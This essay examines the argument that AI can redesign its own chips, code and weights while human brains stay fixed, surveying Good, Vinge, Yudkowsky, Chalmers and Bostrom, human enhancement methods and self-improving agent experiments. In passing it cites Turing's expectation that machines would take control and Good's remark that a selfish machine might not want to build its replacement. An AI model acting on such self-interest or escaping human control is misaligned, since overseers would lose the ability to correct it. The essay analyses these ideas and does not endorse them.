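# Why advanced AI might pull far ahead of humans: the argument that AI can improve its own hardware and software directly

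## What does the argument claim, and who first made it?

One reason to expect advanced AI to pull far ahead of people is that engineers can redesign the chips and software it runs on, but nobody can redesign a human brain. An AI that was a good enough engineer could take over this work, and its abilities could keep rising while human abilities stayed about where they are.

Two terms come up throughout the literature. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI helps build a better AI, which in turn is better at building the next one. An *intelligence explosion* is a very fast rise in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI. (Some economists reserve the phrase for growth that would reach infinity in finite time, but most writers use it loosely.)

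As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. People designed the chips and the code of AI systems, kept records of the designs, and can edit them.
2. Redesigning those parts is engineering work, so an AI with the skill of today's human engineers could do it too.
3. People cannot redesign their own brains in this way.
4. So AI capability can keep rising while human capability stays roughly fixed.

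The conclusion also requires that better designs exist, which the list leaves out. If human ability were already close to the limit for any physical system, an AI could redesign itself for centuries and gain very little. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers judged it unlikely that human processing is anywhere near the limits set by physics. That seems right, though he claimed only that it looks that way on the face of it and gave no estimate.

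### Chips, code and weights

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that takes in numbers (which can stand for text, images or anything else), multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and puts out other numbers, such as a score for each word that might come next. The network multiplies by billions of numbers called *weights*, which determine how it behaves. The weights are set by *training* rather than chosen by engineers. In training, computers run the network on an enormous number of examples, measure how far each output is from the target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

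An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result. The arrangement of the layers and the rule for adjusting the weights are both algorithms, which engineers write as ordinary code. The calculations happen on *chips*, small pieces of silicon that each carry billions of microscopic switches. *Compute* is the amount of calculation available or used, whether for training a model, running it or doing experiments. Better chips supply more compute, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed to reach the same capability.

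Researchers compare the capabilities of AI models by running them on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models from different years can be compared on the same scale.

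The premise that AI systems are editable fits some of these parts better than others. Engineers can read a chip design or a training program and change a line of it. They can also change weights, which are just numbers in a file, but nobody wrote those numbers or has a manual explaining what each one does.

### A gap and an acceleration

People often conflate two conclusions of the argument. One is that AI pulls ahead of people. The other is that AI progress accelerates, because each improvement makes the AI better at improving itself.

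A gap can open even if AI improves at a steady rate. Suppose human ability stays at 100 on some scale, and an AI that starts at the same level gains 10 points a year. After ten years the AI is at 200, though its rate of improvement never increased. This requires that AI systems can be edited, that human brains stay as they are, and that ability above the human level is possible. The gap would still open if human engineers did the redesigning, as long as they could keep improving systems more capable than themselves. It is unclear whether they could, which is why the AI's own engineering skill matters.

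For AI progress to accelerate, the AI also has to do a substantial share of the engineering, a more capable AI has to be a better AI engineer, and its engineering skill has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If all this holds, progress could keep speeding up even with a fixed supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs, which is *self-sustaining acceleration*. This could happen even if people could upgrade their brains, because the brain's limits affect only how far behind people end up.

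So an objection can weaken one conclusion but not the other. Evidence that each round of improvement takes more effort than the last counts against acceleration, but AI could still pull far ahead of humans slowly. A ceiling on AI ability just above human level would count against both conclusions.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing expressed a version of this idea in 1951. He expected that machine thinking, once it had started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Luke Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Turing was thinking of computers that learn, and he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

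The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that whether this led to Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

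Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Chalmers and others date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

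"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better it will be or how soon it will arrive. Suppose people score 100 on some scale, and the first machine to match them designs one that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 115, the next reaches 117.5, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's premise requires, but none ever passes 120. If each machine were instead 10% better than its designer, the premise would still hold, but the score would reach about 259 after ten rounds of design. The premise also does not specify how long each round takes, which could be a week or ten years.

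Software that improves itself and then stalls is familiar. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. A programmer who runs it on its own code might get a 20% gain on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more (his figures are illustrative). J. S. Hall made a related point about the first step. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either people or the AI could keep improving without limit.

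The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the repetition of the design step implicit. Ord deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The term covers systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones from scratch, whether people do most of the work or AI does it alone. It also covers loops that explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops that fizzle. This broad definition is sensible because it leaves open whether self-improvement leads to an explosion.

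Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added a timeline to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He claimed that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030, and he based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also quoted Good's proviso, which many later quotations omit, that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

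Good had taken for granted that engineering could be automated, but Vinge recognized that it might not be. If nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex design work behind each generation of hardware, he argued, hardware performance would level off and no runaway would follow. Vinge also thought it very likely that people using better computer interfaces and networks would reach superhuman ability more easily than a pure AI would, because in people evolution has already solved the hardest problems. If so, the premise that human brains are fixed is true but matters less than it seems, since human capability could rise without any change to the brain.

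Eliezer Yudkowsky made self-modification central to the argument. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, has a section on "seed AI", a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to him and defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Such an AI might start with very little intelligence. According to the summary published with a later rerun of his 1 December 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he later held that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (his word for a sudden explosion) when turned on itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. This claim is much stronger than Good's, and it would make steady improvement, in which a gap opens without acceleration, almost impossible.

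His reasons concerned reinvestment. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, also from 2008, he imagined a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. The friend gains the same amount every year, and nothing compounds. An AI that gets better at chess or office work is in the same position, because only improvements that help make the next improvement count. Yampolskiy makes the same distinction for hardware. A system that acquires more memory of a type it already has runs better but gets no better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster type of memory would count.

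Yudkowsky gave the idea a mathematical form while arguing with the economist Robin Hanson in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. One might ordinarily model capability *y* as a function of time *t*, *y* = *F*(*t*), with capability rising on a schedule that outside effort determines. In the recursive case the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*), so the current level of capability determines how fast it rises. This equation doesn't guarantee an explosion. If *F* is constant, capability rises in a straight line, and Yudkowsky said that a loop whose output is flat or bounded could stay stuck for a billion years. Hanson replied that it remained an open question which AIs, if any, would add recursion of the explosive type. Hanson's position seems the better one on the evidence they had in 2008.

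This picture fits existing AI awkwardly. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists neural networks among the designs that would find it harder to improve themselves, because nobody built them to do so. Neural networks then became the leading form of AI. Such an AI can rewrite its training code much as a human engineer would, but it can't read its weights the way a seed AI was supposed to read its source code.

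Chalmers did the most to make the argument precise. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise has a time limit and an exception for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so someone could accept his conclusion and still expect the transition to take a working lifetime. For simplicity, he also assumed that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system.

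Chalmers explicitly assumes the step that Good skipped. As Yampolskiy reports it, Chalmers argues by induction that if each AI can produce one slightly more capable than itself, enough generations lead to superintelligence. The proof depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. The 10% series satisfies this thesis, but the series that halves its gains and never passes 120 does not. The dispute over acceleration is therefore largely about whether the thesis is true.

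Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose chip speed doubles for every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers said that physics rules this out, but he thought the process might still carry speed far past human levels before it stopped. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) mentions building the computers as one of the points at which the loop could stall, since faster thinking does not by itself make a factory faster.

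Kaj Sotala's main contribution was to describe how an AI could edit itself in practice. It would make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change something different in each, test them intensively over a long period, and delete those in which the change was harmful or useless. For this to work, Sotala adds, the AI must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible, and human designers could build a system with that in mind. He also cites figures on how much software can improve. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, of which a factor of roughly 1,000 came from better hardware and roughly 43,000 from better algorithms. The gain is striking, but it comes from a single type of problem, and human researchers found those algorithms.

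Sotala grants that people already improve themselves recursively in a limited way, since new technologies and better forms of organisation help them develop further technologies. He thinks the unchanged core of the brain keeps this improvement limited, a claim that critics of the argument dispute.

Later claims were more cautious. Good had written "unquestionably", but Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that there was "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

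Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the fullest comparison of brains and machines in this early literature. The passage, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, lists five hardware advantages and five software advantages. Most of them would help an AI from its first day, including faster components, larger storage, and the ability to make exact copies or to pass what one copy has learned to all the others. These advantages support the conclusion that a gap opens between AI and humans even if no AI ever redesigns anything. The argument from redesign depends most on the advantage Bostrom calls editability. His example is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, in which researchers could add neurons to one area of the cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happened. Doing the same in a living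 brain would be far harder.

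## Why can people not redesign their own brains?

Nobody can design a better version of one part of a brain and install it, though people change their brains all the time in other ways. Learning alters the connections between neurons (the brain's signalling cells), sometimes within days, and drugs and surgery alter the brain more crudely.

People cannot redesign their own brains partly because the brain has no blueprint. The nearest thing is the genome, about three billion letters of DNA containing some 23,000 genes that code for proteins, but it works more like a recipe than a technical drawing. Genes steer the brain's growth, the growing brain forms its own connections, and experience then changes them. Most genes also have several functions. The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes mice to which the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave extra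 copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Removing that side effect would require a second edit, which could have side effects of its own.

Another obstacle is that the connections between neurons both store what a person knows and do the computing, so changing how a brain region works could damage what it stores. In a computer, an engineer can replace the processor without affecting the files on the disk. A neural network's weights likewise combine storage and computing, but an engineer can save a copy before changing them, whereas a surgeon has no earlier version of the patient's brain to restore if the change goes wrong.

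Researchers can't test changes on a spare copy of someone's brain, and experiments on animals and volunteers are only a partial substitute. Pearce favours genetic enhancement, but he expects ethics committees to reject most formal proposals. He also says that long-term trials in people would take decades, and that well-controlled ones may be impossible because everyone except identical twins has a different genome.

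Nor can the brain simply grow. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and it sits in a skull that has to pass through the birth canal. Bostrom, in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, names skull volume and energy supply as the most obvious limits on the number of neurons. The owner of a data centre who wants more chips can extend the building and its power supply. (Size isn't everything, though. The human brain is about three and a half times as big as a chimpanzee's, but only a fifth as big as a sperm whale's.)

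### Neurons and transistors

Electronics is much faster than the brain. According to Bostrom's figures in AI Impacts, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times the rate. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less. Light in an optical link between processors travels at 300 million metres a second, and even electrical signals in copper cable travel more than a million times as fast as nerve signals.

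Signal speed limits how big a brain could usefully be. If a signal must travel between any two points and back within a hundredth of a second, the points can be at most 60 centimetres apart, which limits the brain's volume to about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same condition could be as large as a dwarf planet. But a human brain takes up only about 0.0013 cubic metres, so the skull and the energy supply limit its size long before signal speed does.

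A processor core does only a few simple operations per tick, whereas nearly 100 billion neurons work at the same time, so a computer doesn't necessarily think 10 million times faster than a person. Sotala cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that simulating a brain in detail and in real time would most likely take between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. Even at the low end, a machine doing one operation per tick at 2 billion ticks a second would need about 16 years to simulate one second of thought. AI designers don't have to copy the brain in such detail. One of the lower estimates Sotala lists for other designs is 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second, but the same machine would still need 50 seconds for each second of thought.

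Engineers can speed up computation by running many processors at once, but only for work that they can divide. Sotala illustrates this limit with Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from *n* processors as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If *f* is 90%, a thousand processors make the job about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster. If little of its work can run in parallel, an AI with a thousand times more hardware might think only slightly faster. Sotala suggests that the extra hardware could instead let it follow more trains of thought at once. That could matter a lot, since human working memory holds only four or five items at a time.

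Because neurons are slow, anything a person does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Computers therefore have their clearest advantage on long chains of steps that depend on one another, such as arithmetic. Transistor speed alone doesn't determine how much faster an AI would think in general, because that also depends on its algorithms.

### Education, drugs and implants

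People have raised their measured mental performance without redesigning their brains. The usual measure is IQ, which test designers scale so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade over much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflects better reasoning and how much reflects familiarity with the kind of problem on the tests. The rise has since stalled or reversed in several rich countries.

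In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. That is a large effect for this field, but each extra year of school also leaves people less time to use what they gain. Bostrom expected only modest gains from current measures such as better nutrition, according to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of his book.

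Stimulant drugs have smaller effects. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tasks by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, with no clear benefit from amphetamine. On the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, 0.2 would be 3 points, though the trials mostly measured narrower skills such as recall and attention. The effect also wears off, and Pearce concedes that the benefits of such drugs, if any, aren't cumulative.

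A brain-computer interface picks up the electrical activity of neurons through electrodes, and a computer translates it into commands. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, and decoded her attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. By 2025 several companies, including Neuralink and Synchron, were testing implants that let paralysed people move a cursor or type. These devices restore a way of communicating to people who have lost it, but they don't improve the user's thinking, and a healthy person can already get words out faster by talking.

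### Choosing one embryo in ten

Genetic methods come closer to changing how a brain is built. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and then implants an embryo. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the effect of parents choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. Choosing the best of ten embryos would gain an average of 11.5 IQ points over choosing at random, according to the table described in Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).

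The calculation assumes that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Each additional embryo adds less. The best of a hundred lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 18.8 points, which is less than double the gain from ten.

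The gain from selecting embryos by predicted IQ depends on how accurate the prediction is. Clinics would rank embryos by a *polygenic score*, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in large surveys. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) modelled this dependence in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*. If the score has a correlation *r* with IQ, it explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ between people. Half of the variance in the score lies between embryos of the same couple, so the standard deviation of their predicted IQs is 15 × *r*/√2. The best of ten embryos gains on average 1.54 times that, or about 16.3 × *r* IQ points.

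If a genetic score explained half of all variation in IQ, *r* would be 0.71 and the gain would be 11.5 points, as Shulman and Bostrom estimated. The score that Karavani and colleagues tested explained 4.3% of the variation, so the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points. Their simulations with real genomes gave about 3 points, or 2.5 with the five embryos that a typical IVF cycle yields.

Companies now claim larger IQ gains from embryo selection. WAER (2026) reports that Herasight predicts IQ from embryos, while its competitor Orchid sells only health predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts Herasight's claimed gain at six to nine points. In September 2026 a third company, Nucleus Genomics, advertised a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) points out that 14 points is the expected gap between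 the best and worst of ten embryos. Nucleus's white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points.

Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. The formula gives 7.1 points for a score of that strength, so the arithmetic is sound. It is less clear whether the score would explain as much in a clinic. The company tested it on about 40,000 siblings, all of European ancestry. It measured their ability with a single test of verbal and numerical reasoning and adjusted for that test's unreliability. Comparing siblings helps because scores often reflect family background as well as genes. Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. Nucleus's comparison of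 siblings addresses the effect of family background, but it doesn't show how well the score works for people of other ancestries.

Freedom Bunker also reports that the advertising industry's watchdog recommended in September that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had called this kind of screening "nascent and unproven" and advised against using it in clinics. The scepticism seems right for any individual family. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even if a score captured every genetic influence on IQ, a child's actual IQ could fall 13 to 19 points either side of the prediction. They also found that the child with the highest genetic score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of the large families they studied. The Infinitesimal's *Science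 fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates a gain of 6 points from choosing among ten embryos, and notes that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later. That noise would average out over a large population, though, so a small gain could be real even if the parents who paid for it couldn't detect it.

Some of the benefit of embryo selection is lost during IVF, since the top-ranked embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* accounted for such losses using records from two groups of patients. With the genetic scores available in 2016, it estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points, compared with about 3 points for choosing the best of ten embryos if none were lost.

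Nobody will know how well any of this worked for a long time. Sotala notes that a child typically needs close to two or even three decades before doing productive work. An embryo chosen in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and might start a research career between 2047 and 2057. Even if all parents used the screening, each generation gained 7 points, and a generation lasted 25 years, average IQ would rise by 2.8 points a decade, about the pace of the Flynn effect.

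In their paper's abstract, Shulman and Bostrom expected selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They saw more potential in *iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within six months or less, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Several generations of selection could then fit into a few years, with no children born in between, though the children eventually born would still have to grow up. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that a dozen rounds could move a trait by many standard deviations, but warns that the method depends on many laboratory breakthroughs and may be decades away.

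Gene editing would change DNA directly instead of choosing among the combinations that chance has produced. It has shown no measured effect on human intelligence so far. The gene-edited babies born in China in 2018 carried edits meant to protect them from HIV. Branwen lists several obstacles. Each edit adds very little, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Polygenic scores show which variants go along with a trait, but those often don't cause it. Edits can also damage DNA elsewhere in the genome, and current methods can make only a few edits at a time. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo testing, a rival method, but the obstacles Branwen lists support the same conclusion.

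### Could biological enhancement compound?

These small effects come from the methods people have now. Pearce argues that the methods will improve, and that biology can have its own intelligence explosion. In his scenario, people later this century edit the genes in their own living bodies, which makes them better at designing further edits. They grow new neurons and perhaps enlarge the skull to make room for them. User-friendly software handles the details, so only a few participants need to understand DNA at the level of individual letters.

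Nothing in the logic of recursive self-improvement rules out people redesigning their own brains. They can't do it with current technology, but if Pearce is right, they may be able to one day.

Editing human brains would be slow. Pearce says that improvements passed down through embryos would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years to build up, so he puts his hopes in editing adults, which avoids the wait for a child to grow up. But an edit to a living brain still has to reach enormous numbers of cells, take effect, and run long enough for someone to notice any harm it does, and biology limits how fast those steps can happen. Pearce himself says that software can be "cheaply and rapidly edited, tested and debugged".

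He answers that people would use AI to simulate edits before trying them. That would help, but it would also make biological enhancement depend on AI good enough to predict what a genetic change does to a brain, and AI that capable might well be useful for improving AI too. So biological enhancement could compound and still fall behind AI. It would have a better chance if AI progress stalled for a long time, or if governments held AI back and let human enhancement go ahead.

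### Brains copied into software

Whole brain emulation would avoid most of the biological delays. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. The result, which Sotala calls an *upload*, would be a human mind without the biology. Like an AI, it could try out changes on copies of itself. The skull would no longer limit its size, and a bigger power supply could support more hardware. Sotala notes that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes by altering its simulated neurons. It could also save a snapshot of itself while rested and return to it whenever it got tired.

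An upload would still lack a blueprint, because it would inherit the tangled wiring that evolution and experience produced. Sotala expects uploads to be harder to modify than purpose-built AIs, especially if people learn to copy brains before they understand them. Bostrom adds in AI Impacts that the first emulations couldn't easily swap memories, because they would have no standard format for storing them. Ethical limits might also remain, because if an upload is a person, making a thousand altered copies and deleting the failures would closely resemble the experiments that ethics committees now forbid.

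Emulation is also a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many. An emulation would also need more than a wiring map, which doesn't fully record how each cell responds to its inputs.

Still, a human mind running as software would escape most of the obstacles to redesign, because they come from being made of living cells. The argument therefore separates digital minds, including uploaded human ones, from biological minds. An upload would probably improve more slowly than an AI that engineers had designed to be edited, and people who kept their biological brains could fall behind both.

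## Which parts of an AI system can be redesigned?

Engineers can edit an AI system in ways that nobody can edit a brain, but some layers of the system are much easier to change than others. The layers range from the program people use to the factory that makes the chips.

The top layer is the *scaffold*, an ordinary program wrapped around a model. A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. The scaffold gives the model instructions, stores notes for it, runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so the model can search files or use a web browser. A model and its scaffold together make up an *agent*. The weights are the next layer down, followed by the training code, the training data and the *architecture*, which is the arrangement of the neural network.

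All of this runs on *kernels*, small, heavily used programs that each perform one basic operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. *Compilers* translate engineers' code into instructions the chip can carry out. The chip starts as a description of its logic in a language such as Verilog. Engineers then use software to place the circuits and wires on the silicon. They send the finished design to the factory in a step called *tape-out*.

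| Layer | Example of a change | How engineers test it | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Let the model replace one line of a file instead of rewriting the whole file | Run the agent on a set of tasks and count the successes | Minutes to hours |
| Weights | Train the existing model further on new examples (*fine-tuning*) | Compare benchmark scores before and after | Hours to weeks |
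| Training method and data | Change the rule for adjusting the weights, or remove poor examples | Train a small model, then a large one | Minutes to days for a small model, about three months for a leading one |
| Architecture | Change how the parts of the network connect | Train a small model, then a large one | Minutes to days for a small model, about three months for a leading one |
| Kernels and compilers | Reorder a calculation so that the chip spends less time waiting for data | Check that the answers still match, then time the program | Minutes to hours |
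| Chip logic | Rewrite the Verilog for a circuit that multiplies numbers | Simulate the circuit and compare its outputs with the specification | Hours to days for one block, months for a whole chip |
| Chip layout | Move a block of memory closer to the circuits that use it | Estimate speed, power use and area with software | Hours to days for one block, months for a whole chip |
| Manufacturing process | Make the transistors smaller | Produce test chips and measure how many work | Months for a batch, years for a new generation of the process |

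The three-month figure comes from Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and applies to leading models in March 2025. The other times are only rough guides. They vary a lot with the size of the change and don't include the time needed to devise it.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and model changes as slower but more stable, with gains that carry over to many tasks. The layers depend on each other. A new architecture may run slowly until someone writes kernels for it, and a new chip needs a compiler. Manufacturing is the hardest step to undo, because correcting a mistake in a finished chip usually means making another batch.

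### A thousand variants at once

Most ideas for improving a program don't work, so it matters a great deal how easily an engineer can test and discard them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent running for two days to find ways of training a small language model faster. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of less than 3%. The same changes made the training of a larger (though still fairly small) model 11% faster.

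Copying makes the search even faster. Suppose an engineer has a thousand variants of a program, and each takes five minutes to test. One computer would need about three and a half days. With a thousand computers, the engineer can test all the variants in five minutes, one on each computer, then keep the best and delete the rest. The original file is unchanged, so the engineer can go back to it if the new version turns out to have a fault. The number of variants that can be tested at once depends on how much hardware is available.

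The top scorer may be no better than the original, though. Suppose none of the thousand changes makes any difference, and every variant has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 test tasks. The scores would still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The best of the thousand would typically score about 60%, which would look like a large improvement. Testing the winner again on new tasks would expose the error, but it takes more time and compute.

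Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system whose agents rewrite their own scaffolds, and it deals with this problem by testing in stages. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system makes the change first and then measures the result.

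The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one to modify, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tries the new agent on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. Agents that pass get another 50 tasks, and the best of them get 140 more. The system archives every version that runs and can still edit code, and discards the others.

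After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent. The gains also carried over to another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of a larger set of tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the rewritten one.

Keeping an archive helped because the system could go back to earlier agents and build on them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than the versions they came from, yet later changes built on them successfully. When the researchers removed the archive, so that every change built on the latest working agent, the system did worse because one bad change made the next improvement harder to find.

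None of this works without a good test of the results. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a person who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. AlphaEvolve, a newer Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, relies on automatic scoring instead. Zhang and colleagues also scored their agents automatically, but people chose the benchmark and wrote the procedure for selecting agents, which the agents could not change.

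### Weights that nobody can read

The agents in that experiment edited readable Python code but did not change their weights. Weights are much harder to edit deliberately, because a single fact or skill usually depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts and skills. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the numbers inside a network do.

Research into how AI models work internally has had some success. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that the pattern was a real step in the calculation. But they reported that their method gave satisfying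 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

Researchers can also edit a model's weights directly to change individual facts it has learned. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that under realistic conditions such edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier tests, and that the methods failed badly after a thousand edits in a row. Making a model a better engineer would be much harder than changing a single fact, since nobody knows which weights to change.

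In practice, developers change a model's weights by training it. A July 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues groups the ways a model can contribute to its own training by the source of the training signal. The model can generate its own examples, judge its own outputs, or learn from the results of attempting tasks, and none of these methods requires anyone to interpret the weights.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model given new information writes a "self-edit". The self-edit may restate the information as training examples, choose training settings, or call on other tools. Ordinary fine-tuning then uses the self-edit to make lasting changes to the model's weights. To teach the model to write useful self-edits, the researchers rewarded it according to how well the updated model performed. They tested SEAL on absorbing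 new facts and on learning new tasks from a few examples, and called the results a promising step.

SEAL gives a model some control over its own training, but the model doesn't edit its weights directly and can't inspect them to see what a self-edit did. Further training can also damage what a model already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. If developers notice the damage, they can restore the old weights from a saved copy.

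### Improving a model without understanding it

An AI can help build a better model without understanding its own weights. It can change the training code, the data or the architecture, train a new model, and test whether the result is better. AISafety.info makes a similar point, saying that "not all self-modification requires interpretability". Human engineers have built successive generations of better models this way while understanding very little of what the weights do, so an AI with the same engineering skill should be able to do the same.

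Unreadable weights make improving a model slower and less precise. An engineer can often fix a program by correcting the line responsible for a fault, but fixing a model usually means training it again and checking whether the fault is gone. When a change requires training a new leading model, each full test takes months. Engineers can try changes on small models first, but a change that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one.

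Forethought's calculations suggest that retraining would slow a feedback loop but not stop it. A training method that is twice as efficient can produce an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time if the work divides well between chips. Developers would have to use some of their gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. Once AI does all the research, Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before progress goes twice as fast without retraining, and about six times with it.

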